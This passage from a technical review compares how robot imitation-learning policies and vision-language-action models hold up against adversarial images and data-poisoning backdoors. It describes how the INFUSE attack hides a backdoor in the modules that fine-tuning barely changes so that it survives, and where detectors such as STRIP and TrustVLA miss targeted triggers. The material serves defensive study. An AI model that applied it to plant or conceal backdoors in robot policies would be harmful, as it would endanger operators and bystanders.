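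Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, later compared five behaviour-cloning methods that all use a ResNet-18 image encoder. For each policy, they computed a single pattern to add to every camera image. The table gives success rates before and after the attack on three simulated tasks, from easiest to hardest.

| Policy | Lift a cube | Move a can | Fit a square nut over a peg |
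|---|---|---|---|
| Plain behaviour cloning (regression) | 97 → 7% | 76 → 0% | 50 → 0% |
| LSTM-GMM (predicts a mixture of likely actions) | 95 → 0% | 90 → 5% | 51 → 0% |
| Implicit behaviour cloning (scores candidate actions) | 76 → 69% | 2 → 1% | 0 → 1% |
| Diffusion Policy | 100 → 47% | 97 → 0% | 96 → 1% |
| VQ-BeT (predicts codes for groups of actions) | 100 → 41% | 97 → 1% | 59 → 2% |

Kalra and colleagues conclude, almost entirely from results on the easiest task, that Diffusion Policy and implicit behaviour cloning are more robust than plain regression. Diffusion Policy's 47% result on that task has a standard deviation of 34 points over three runs, and the policy failed almost completely on the other two tasks. Implicit behaviour cloning could hardly do those two tasks in the first place.

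On the easiest task, lifting a cube, the vulnerability also depended on the particular trained network. A pattern computed for one Diffusion Policy was tested on another trained by the same method, which still succeeded 97% of the time. On the two harder tasks, patterns computed for one network also worked on another, cutting success to 0% and 12%.

Among VLAs, the closest comparison is in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026), in which Ye, Chen and colleagues altered images to make already trained models carry out a different task. Three of the models share a vision-language backbone and differ in the action head, while the token model has another backbone. The table shows how often the robot completed the attacker's task in scenes used to compute the attack.

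| Action head | Whole image altered, older attack | Whole image altered, new attack | Patch, older attack | Patch, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PI (flow matching) | 54.8% | 89.2% | 56.0% | 69.6% |
| GR00T (flow matching) | 63.2% | 96.4% | 36.0% | 50.8% |
| OFT (regression) | 28.4% | 94.0% | 23.6% | 19.2% |
| FAST (tokens) | 11.6% | 56.8% | 48.4% | 58.8% |

The regression head looks fairly safe against the older whole-image attack but almost defenceless against the new one on the same tasks. It was also the hardest to redirect with a patch, though the patch tests used different tasks, which may explain part of the reversal. Even so, the ranking of the heads by vulnerability changes from one attack to the next.

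It is hard to use the same attack on different trained models, because the attacker usually computes the image change from the output of the model's own action head. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) could not apply four patch attacks designed for OpenVLA's action tokens directly to π0. Poisoned demonstrations avoid this problem because researchers can train every model on exactly the same files.

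### What confounds the comparisons

The published models differ in many ways besides the action head, and each of the main differences could make a head look more or less vulnerable than it is.

| What else differs | Example | Possible effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | OpenVLA and π0 learned from different robot data, Diffusion Policy from none | One encoder may already recognise the trigger, while another has to learn it |
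| Size | 450 million parameters in SmolVLA, 7 billion in OpenVLA | A larger model may memorise a rare example sooner |
| Full or low-rank fine-tuning | Syeda and Elmahallawy trained all of SmolVLA but only a small set of added weights in OpenVLA | Fewer trainable weights may slow the learning of a trigger |
| Chunk length | For each new image, OpenVLA executes one action and π0 executes five in the tests by Huang and colleagues | Longer chunks made the drift attack in *SilentDrift* more effective |
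| Inputs | OpenVLA-OFT can use joint positions, OpenVLA can't | One model has more information for noticing the trigger |
| Clean success | 76.5% for OpenVLA, 97.1% for OpenVLA-OFT | A clumsy model fails more often at the attacker's task too |

Clean success is the hardest of these to separate from the head, because the head affects it. In *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (2026), a token head that predicts one token at a time scored at least 15 percentage points below every alternative in a controlled comparison. *StarVLA-α* (2026) also found a token head worse on nearly all benchmarks, while regression and two flow-matching designs performed about equally well on the same backbone. A comparison of regression with flow matching would therefore be easier to interpret than one that includes token heads.

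Two policies that both use diffusion heads can perform very differently under attack. DP-Attacker's patches, placed on the table in the simulator, cut success at moving a can to 16% for a Diffusion Policy with a convolutional denoising network and 44% for one with a transformer. On a harder task, hanging up a tool, the convolutional version scored 48% and the transformer version 2%.

### An experiment that would isolate the action head

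Much of the software for a fair test already exists. *StarVLA* (2026), an open codebase, lets researchers attach four kinds of action head to the same backbone and train them on the same data. *RoboPlayground* (2026) used it to train regression and flow-matching models with the same backbone (about 4 billion parameters), delta actions and 16-step chunks.

The experiment would fine-tune each version on the same demonstrations, including the same poisoned ones. The trigger should be an ordinary object chosen in advance, because tuning it to one model would bias the comparison. All versions should receive the same inputs, have the same parts of the backbone trained, and execute the same number of actions before taking a new image. The planted behaviours should include both a simple failure and a complete task, since OpenVLA's results show that models can rank differently on the two.

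A comparison would need several poisoning rates, because every model learns the backdoor if the rate is too high and none does if it is too low. Training at several rates would show how many poisoned demonstrations each action head needs. Each rate also needs several training runs, because DropVLA's trigger word worked almost perfectly in some runs and hardly at all in others. Running more trials on one trained model can't replace those runs. Even with 500 trials per model and a success rate near 80%, a five-percentage-point difference between two models is only about twice its standard error.

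Each head also needs two controls. The first is an unpoisoned model tested with the trigger in view. The second is a model trained on the same number of demonstrations of the planted task, but with an instruction that accurately describes it. If the second control drops the cup as often as the backdoored model does, the head is bad at the task, and its low score is weak evidence that it resists backdoors.

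The heads may learn at different speeds, so it would be useful to compare them after equal training and again at equal clean success. Repeating the experiment with the backbone frozen would show whether a difference comes from the head itself or from how it changes the image features during training. A faint trigger would test the prediction that sampling heads are easier to disrupt and harder to control.

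ACT and Diffusion Policy need a smaller version of the same test, with the same image encoder, demonstrations and chunk length for both. It would take much less compute because both models are small.

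## Do backdoors survive fine-tuning, and can they be detected or removed?

Fine-tuning a downloaded VLA on clean demonstrations might remove a backdoor, but the behaviour-cloning loss doesn't penalise the backdoor. The share of triggered time steps, *p*, is zero in clean data, so the triggered part of the loss disappears. A policy that drops the cup whenever a certain mug is in view has the same loss on this data as one that never drops it. Fine-tuning can therefore remove the backdoor only as a side effect of other weight changes, and the backdoor's survival depends on how much those changes affect the weights that encode it.

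In several tests, fine-tuning on clean data was not enough to remove the backdoor. *FlowHijack*'s backdoor in π0 kept at least two-thirds of its strength through 10,000 steps of clean fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned screw-sorting policy on three increasing amounts of clean data. With the trigger in view, the attack still succeeded in four, four and three out of five runs, respectively, and the robot never completed its task.

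Fine-tuning is also slow to remove unwanted behavior that has no trigger. In *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained ACT, Diffusion Policy and π0.5 on 130 demonstrations, 30 of which taught the arm to release a cup in the wrong place. They then compared each policy with one retrained without those 30. A short round of fine-tuning on the good demonstrations closed 1.6% of the gap between the original and retrained policies' actions for ACT, and 4.6% for π0.5. The fine-tuned π0.5 still completed 18 of 20 trials on a real arm, so a policy can pass an ordinary test while most of the effect of the bad demonstrations remains.

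### INFUSE and the parts that fine-tuning barely changes

*Inject Once Survive Later* (February 2026) introduced INFUSE, an attack designed to survive users' fine-tuning of the released model. To decide where to put the backdoor, the attacker fine-tunes a clean copy on several tasks and measures how much each part changes. The image encoder, the language model, and the layer connecting them changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the action head and the layer that takes in joint positions.

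INFUSE freezes the parts of the model that fine-tuning changes a lot and trains the backdoor only into the stable parts. The training demonstrations pair an object, such as a blue mug, with the actions the attacker wants. When users later fine-tune the model, they mostly change the parts that don't hold the backdoor.

The table shows results after clean fine-tuning, averaged over tasks, with the ASR calculated by *BadVLA*'s formula.

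| Model and test | Clean success, no attack | Clean success, INFUSE | Success with trigger, INFUSE | ASR, INFUSE | ASR, *BadVLA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 96.4% | 95.0% | 3.1% | 95.3% | 31.7% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 96.8% | 90.7% | 8.2% | 85.9% | 45.2% |
| SpatialVLA, SimplerEnv | 42.7% | 40.8% | 0.7% | 91.7% | 39.4% |
| OpenVLA, real Franka arm | 29.3% | 28.3% | 5.3% | 79.8% | 36.6% |

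The LIBERO results are the most reliable. On three of the four SpatialVLA tasks, even the unattacked model succeeded in only 17 to 29% of trials, so a different outcome in a few trials would change the attack success rate considerably. The real-arm tasks have the same problem.

Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning depends mostly on which parts of the model it is trained into. When the attacker trained a backdoor into the whole OpenVLA model, the attack success rate after the user's fine-tuning was 42.2%. The rate was 10.8% when the attacker trained the same backdoor only into the parts that fine-tuning changes a lot, because the user's training overwrote them.

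Fu and colleagues independently repeated the attack. After clean fine-tuning, their models completed 93 to 98% of clean trials but none of the 500 triggered trials on each LIBERO suite.

*BadVLA*'s low scores are harder to interpret because its paper reported that every triggered trial still failed after further training on another LIBERO suite. The two tests differ in when the attacker planted the backdoor and what the user trained on afterwards, and no experiment has tested these factors separately, so a user can't safely assume that fine-tuning will remove even this older attack.

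The "OpenVLA" in these tests is evidently OpenVLA-OFT, since it has a separate action head and a joint-position input. The original OpenVLA has neither and produces actions with its language model, so the split between its stable and unstable parts may be different.

### Inspecting or replacing the stable parts

*Inject Once Survive Later* also suggests that defenders check for modules that change unusually little during fine-tuning. This check alone can't distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one, because the same modules change little in a clean model too, which is why the attacker chose them.

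Comparing the download with a trusted copy before fine-tuning is more promising. If a file is labeled OpenVLA, any difference from the official weights needs an explanation, and the user can switch to the official copy. This doesn't help if the official publisher planted the backdoor or if the model has no earlier version.

SmolVLA can also be checked against the public SmolVLM-2 weights. Its developers kept the pretrained VLM frozen, so those layers should match apart from any change of number format, and a mismatch would suggest tampering. However, a user who also freezes the VLM during fine-tuning leaves any backdoor in it unchanged. Robot training changed all the weights in OpenVLA and π0, so restoring the original VLM would discard much of what the policy had learned.

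Users could also retrain the stable parts more aggressively on clean data. This would take a lot of compute in a model with billions of parameters, and the loss would still contain no term that targets the backdoor. *Inject Once Survive Later* tests three defences, but not this one.

ACT and Diffusion Policy, which users normally train almost from scratch, are less exposed to this kind of attack.

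### Why defences from image classification work poorly

Several robot studies have used backdoor defences developed for image classifiers. The table shows the average ASR that remains on LIBERO after these defences are applied. Fu and colleagues calculate ASR as the relative drop in task success when the trigger appears, while the INFUSE paper uses *BadVLA*'s formula.

| Defence | *BadVLA*, tested by Fu and colleagues | INFUSE, tested by Fu and colleagues | INFUSE, its own paper |
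|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 95.3% |
| JPEG compression to quality 20 | 100% | 100% | 87.5% |
| Random noise added to images | 100% | 100% | 91.5% |
| Resetting the 20% of modules that changed most | 99.9% | 60.1% | 90.4% |

Compressing images or adding noise can stop an attack that relies on a faint pixel pattern, because both destroy fine detail. They are less likely to stop an attack triggered by an object such as a mug, which remains recognizable in a degraded image.

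Resetting modules requires a clean base model, because the defence compares the two models and undoes the largest changes. After a user has fine-tuned an INFUSE model, the largest changes are probably the user's own, in the action head, so the defence may reset harmless parts and leave the backdoor in place. In Fu and colleagues' tests, the ASR after resetting was 20.9% on the Spatial suite but 98.9% on Goal.

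Fine-pruning removes units that seem suspicious, typically because clean images hardly activate them, but it did more harm than the attack. After pruning, the INFUSE model completed none of its 500 clean trials on the Spatial suite and 43% of its clean trials on Object. A classifier can tolerate some damage because it only needs the correct label to score highest, but a robot needs a long run of good actions. If each of 200 steps had an independent 1% chance of a fatal error, the robot would finish only 13% of its trials.

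Detectors designed for classifiers are also hard to apply to robot policies. STRIP, for instance, alters an input in many ways and checks whether the prediction stays the same, because a trigger usually forces a classifier to give one fixed label. A backdoored robot policy outputs actions instead of labels, and these change from moment to moment even while the robot carries out the attacker's task.

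*TMT* (2026), which introduces a detector built for VLAs, also adapted STRIP to OpenVLA-OFT. On tasks absent from its calibration data, STRIP caught 23% of runs with *BadVLA*'s trigger, 4% with GoBA's toxic-warning box and 1% with DropVLA's trigger. Setting the alarm threshold was part of the problem, since STRIP usually scored GoBA runs higher than clean ones and caught 80% of them when its calibration data covered every task. STRIP also needs several predictions for each observation, which made it too slow for the real robot.

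### Finding the trigger and painting over it

Three defences locate the trigger in the camera image, cover it up and pass the cleaned image to the policy. They don't change the policy's weights, so they can't damage its skills the way pruning does.

Zhang and colleagues built a defence for their industrial arms. It uses clean demonstrations to mark the areas that matter for the task, then covers any other regions that attract the policy's attention. The robot completed all five triggered runs of the sorting task, although the table also lists one successful attack, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Running the defence on a small on-board computer reduced output from 32 to 29 task cycles in ten minutes. The method assumes that the trigger lies away from the task, so it would miss a sticker on the screw itself.

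Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Betrays*, published a method called Bera in February. (This is not the Li of the unlearning study.) They observed that a trigger hardly affects attention in a model's early layers but draws it away from the task in the deeper ones. Bera therefore looks for image tokens that are unusual in two ways. It first collects the final-layer features of image tokens from successful clean runs and computes their mean μ and covariance Σ. For a new token *b*, the score is

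$$s = (b-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (b-\mu)$$

which is large when the token lies far from the clean ones, allowing for how much they normally vary. Bera then keeps only the high-scoring tokens that also receive strong attention in the deeper layers. It hides those patches, and a separate network, trained on the user's own images, fills them in from the surroundings.

The defence was tested on real robots running OpenVLA and DexGraspVLA, a VLA for robot hands. The trigger was a checkerboard covering 10% of the camera's view, and the attack success rate (ASR) counts only the unsafe movement that the attacker chose. Over four tasks with 30 trials each, the defence reduced the ASR from 90–97% on both models to 3–7% on OpenVLA and 3–13% on DexGraspVLA. Task success without the trigger dropped by at most 3.3 percentage points. The best of six older defences still left an ASR of 43–63% on OpenVLA.

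Even when Bera stopped the unsafe movement, the robot did not always complete the task. DexGraspVLA completed 74% of the triggered trials with Bera, compared with 34% with the best older method. Bera was also less effective when the trigger was a red bottle cap, which Li and colleagues attribute to the cap fitting naturally into the scene. This is a serious limitation because attackers would most likely choose ordinary objects as triggers.

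TrustVLA, a defence by Fu and colleagues, detects triggers by calculating how uncertain the model is about each part of the image at each layer. In clean runs, this uncertainty varies across the scene, but a trigger makes it nearly uniform. When this happens, TrustVLA temporarily masks small regions one at a time. It identifies a region as the trigger and covers it only if masking that region returns the uncertainty to normal.

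On OpenVLA, TrustVLA reduced the average attack success rate from 100% to 7.0% for *BadVLA* and 2.2% for INFUSE. It raised no false alarms in 2,000 clean trials for either attack, and it added 6 to 21 milliseconds to each clean prediction of about 110 milliseconds. Fu and colleagues also trained two backdoors with the extra aim of evading the detector, and TrustVLA still caught all 100 triggered trials.

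Results on π0.5 varied more. Against *BadVLA*'s trigger, the policy completed 91% of trials on the Spatial suite but 61% on Long, compared with 80% on Long without a trigger. On a real arm with the trigger in view, TrustVLA raised success from one in 30 trials to 15 in 30 on one task and 24 in 30 on another. Without the trigger, the same policy had completed 17 and 28 trials on those tasks.

TrustVLA covers at most about 6% of the image. It can't recover from a tint over the whole image or from a trigger that is part of an object the robot needs. In those cases, it is meant to stop the robot.

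### TMT and unfamiliar tasks

*TMT* (October 2026) addresses the false alarms that a detector might raise when a robot starts a new task and produces unfamiliar observations. It learns from trusted runs without a trigger and needs access to the policy's internal features.

It has two parts. One examines the tokens entering the model's backbone. During training, it mixes the tokens *X* from clean runs with random noise ε and teaches a network *f* to predict ε − *X*. With no noise mixed in, the best prediction is −*X*, since the noise averages zero. The anomaly score is therefore

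$$s = \frac{\lVert X + f(X, 0; c)\rVert^2}{Nd}$$

where *N* is the number of tokens, *d* is the length of each token and *c* summarises the previous observation. For familiar tokens the two terms nearly cancel. The other part predicts how the tokens will change from one layer to the next and raises an alarm if the prediction is badly wrong.

The main test used OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO's Long suite. The detectors were trained on three tasks and tested on the other seven. A second test gave the detectors clean runs from every task. Each cell shows the share of triggered runs detected, followed by the share of clean runs with a false alarm.

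| Attack | TMT, new tasks | TMT, all tasks known | TrustVLA, new tasks | TrustVLA, all tasks known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadVLA* | 100 / 0.6% | 100 / 1.6% | 100 / 0.6% | 100 / 0.2% |
| GoBA | 83.4 / 8.6% | 95.4 / 0.6% | 18.0 / 50.9% | 18.6 / 22.2% |
| DropVLA | 73.6 / 0% | 100 / 1.3% | 0.4 / 0.4% | 10.0 / 21.9% |

*BadVLA* is easy to detect because it pushes the image features far from normal. GoBA makes the robot pick up the wrong object competently, so each movement looks normal. TrustVLA failed to detect most GoBA runs even when all the tasks were familiar, so unfamiliar tasks can't be the main reason for the misses. A competitor ran these tests on a model TrustVLA wasn't tuned for, but they suggest that good results against *BadVLA* are little evidence of how well a defense detects targeted attacks.

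TMT's high detection rates on new tasks apply to a robot whose backdoor has already activated once on a familiar task, where TMT could recognise it. TMT chooses which pair of layers to monitor only after it has flagged a suspicious run on a familiar task and confirmed it from its own scores. Without the layer monitor, TMT detected only 0.6% of GoBA runs and 15.2% of DropVLA runs on new tasks.

False alarms are also a problem when triggers are rare. If one run in 1,000 contained GoBA's trigger, then at the detection and false-alarm rates for new tasks, 1,000 runs would produce about 86 false alarms and, on average, less than one real detection. An operator might soon start to ignore the alarm.

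Detection can be too slow to stop attacks that need only a moment. On new tasks, TMT's alarm for DropVLA came an average of 5.7 predictions after the trigger appeared. DropVLA is designed to open the gripper within 0.05 seconds, so the robot would probably have dropped the object before the alarm.

TMT also detected 88% of GoBA runs on π0.5 and 83% on the small model VLA-Adapter, with almost no false alarms. On a real arm running π0.5, it detected every triggered run on two new tasks and raised no false alarms. A much simpler detector that uses only the robot's own state did the same, which suggests that the real-arm test was fairly easy.

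### Removing a backdoor once the trigger is known

*TMT* includes a preliminary method for removing backdoors. It keeps a frozen copy of the backdoored policy, π, and trains a second copy, π_ψ, to give the frozen policy's normal response whether or not the trigger is present:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \pi_\psi(o)-\pi(o)\rVert^2 + \lVert \pi_\psi(\tilde o)-\pi(o)\rVert^2\big]$$

Here *o* is a clean observation and õ is the same scene with the trigger. This restores the part of the loss that clean fine-tuning lacks, but uses the correct actions instead of the attacker's.

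On the Long suite, success with the trigger present rose from 0% to 92.2% for BadVLA, from 0.4% to 94.8% for GoBA and from 0% to 95.5% for DropVLA. Success without the trigger changed by no more than 2.2 percentage points. However, the defender must know the trigger well enough to recreate it in matching scenes. The method can therefore repair a policy after an incident, but it can't clean a downloaded policy that might contain an unknown backdoor.

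*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) proposes removing a backdoor by subtracting a change associated with it from the model's weights. The method was developed for vision-language models such as CLIP, which matches images with text. INFUSE puts its backdoor in the vision and language parts of a VLA, so the method might also work on VLAs, but nobody seems to have tried it on a robot policy.

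### Checking demonstrations before training

Filtering the data would protect every architecture, because it happens before anyone chooses a model. No published test appears to measure how well filtering catches backdoors in robot demonstrations. Bühler and Schutera leave dataset auditing and the detection of unusual trajectories to future work, and ask how few poisoned demonstrations an auditor could still find.

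Training data can be checked for signs of the known attacks. A simple test for movement would find Bühler and Schutera's still-frame demonstrations. Automatically comparing the recorded commands with the arm's movement could catch DropVLA's altered gripper commands and *State Backdoor*'s reversed actions.

Checking the commands against the video would not catch GoBA, because people really did steer the arm to the box, so the two match. But the video doesn't match the instruction, which asks for a different object, and a vision-language model could look for such mismatches. Kalra and colleagues' clean-label attack on a driving policy would pass both checks, because all its actions are correct.

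Training loss can also help identify poisoned demonstrations. In their unlearning study, Li and colleagues ranked the demonstrations in a simulated dataset by a loss-based score, and the 60 most suspicious were all ones they had contaminated. But those demonstrations taught bad behaviour that didn't depend on a trigger. A trigger makes the attacker's actions predictable, so once a policy has learned the backdoor, its loss on the poisoned demonstrations may be as low as on the rest.

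A digital signature on a dataset can show who published it and that nobody has altered it since, but a malicious contributor could sign poisoned data. If someone later discovers the poisoning, reliable provenance records would let users find everything from that contributor and retrain without it.

Retraining ACT takes a few hours, but repeating the pretraining of a large VLA is beyond most users. The unlearning study tested a repair on ACT that needs less computation than retraining. It trains the policy towards good actions at the points where the bad demonstrations had caused errors. The repaired robot succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, against 20 of 20 for a policy retrained without the bad data. But a test based on the policy's loss could still identify the removed demonstrations perfectly, so the repair corrected the behaviour but left traces of the data in the policy. Nobody has tested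 whether a trigger could bring back behaviour corrected this way.

### Which defences fit which policies

A defence can only notice a trigger in the information it examines.

| Defence | What it needs | Tested on | Where else it could apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' image cleaning | Clean demonstrations, attention over the image | Apparently ACT | VLAs, for visual triggers away from the task |
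| Bera | Clean runs, image tokens, attention | OpenVLA, DexGraspVLA | SmolVLA and π0, for visual triggers |
| TrustVLA | Clean runs, internal features, attention | OpenVLA, π0.5 | SmolVLA and π0, for visual triggers |
| TMT's detector | Clean runs, features from every layer | OpenVLA-OFT, π0.5, VLA-Adapter | SmolVLA and π0; the others would need a redesign |
| TMT's removal method | The trigger, matching scenes | Three attacks on LIBERO's Long suite | Potentially all five |

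Bera and TrustVLA can't detect a trigger in the arm's starting position because they examine only the image. They also don't work with the usual Diffusion Policy, whose convolutional networks produce no attention map over image tokens. TMT might detect a joint-position trigger in SmolVLA, where the joint readings pass through the VLM as a token. In π0, the readings go straight to the action expert, so a detector that monitors only the VLM would miss the trigger.

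TMT's removal method compares actions, so in principle it works with any policy. But SmolVLA, π0 and Diffusion Policy generate actions from random noise, so both copies of the policy would have to start from the same noise. Otherwise, training would penalise differences unrelated to the trigger.

No backdoor defence appears to have worked in a published test on SmolVLA or Diffusion Policy. The defences tested in *State Backdoor* barely lowered the attack's success rate. The evidence for ACT is the five runs on an industrial arm. The only tests on π0 itself are in *FlowHijack*, where fine-tuning and a movement filter both left much of the backdoor in place. TrustVLA and TMT have worked better on its successor, π0.5. There is more evidence for OpenVLA than for any of the other policies, but nearly all of it concerns triggers in the camera image.

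For ACT and Diffusion Policy, a simple monitor may be a better starting point than a defence built for VLAs. Random network distillation, the detector that matched TMT on the real arm, learns what normal robot states look like and needs no access to the policy. In simulation it failed on new tasks, but an ACT or Diffusion Policy robot normally has only one task. When the detector was trained on all the tasks, it caught 99% of BadVLA runs, 86% of GoBA runs and 60% of DropVLA runs on OpenVLA-OFT, with false alarms in 3 to 4% of clean runs. Detection took 11 to 26 predictions, which might be soon enough to interrupt a long planted task but not to stop the robot from letting go of an object.
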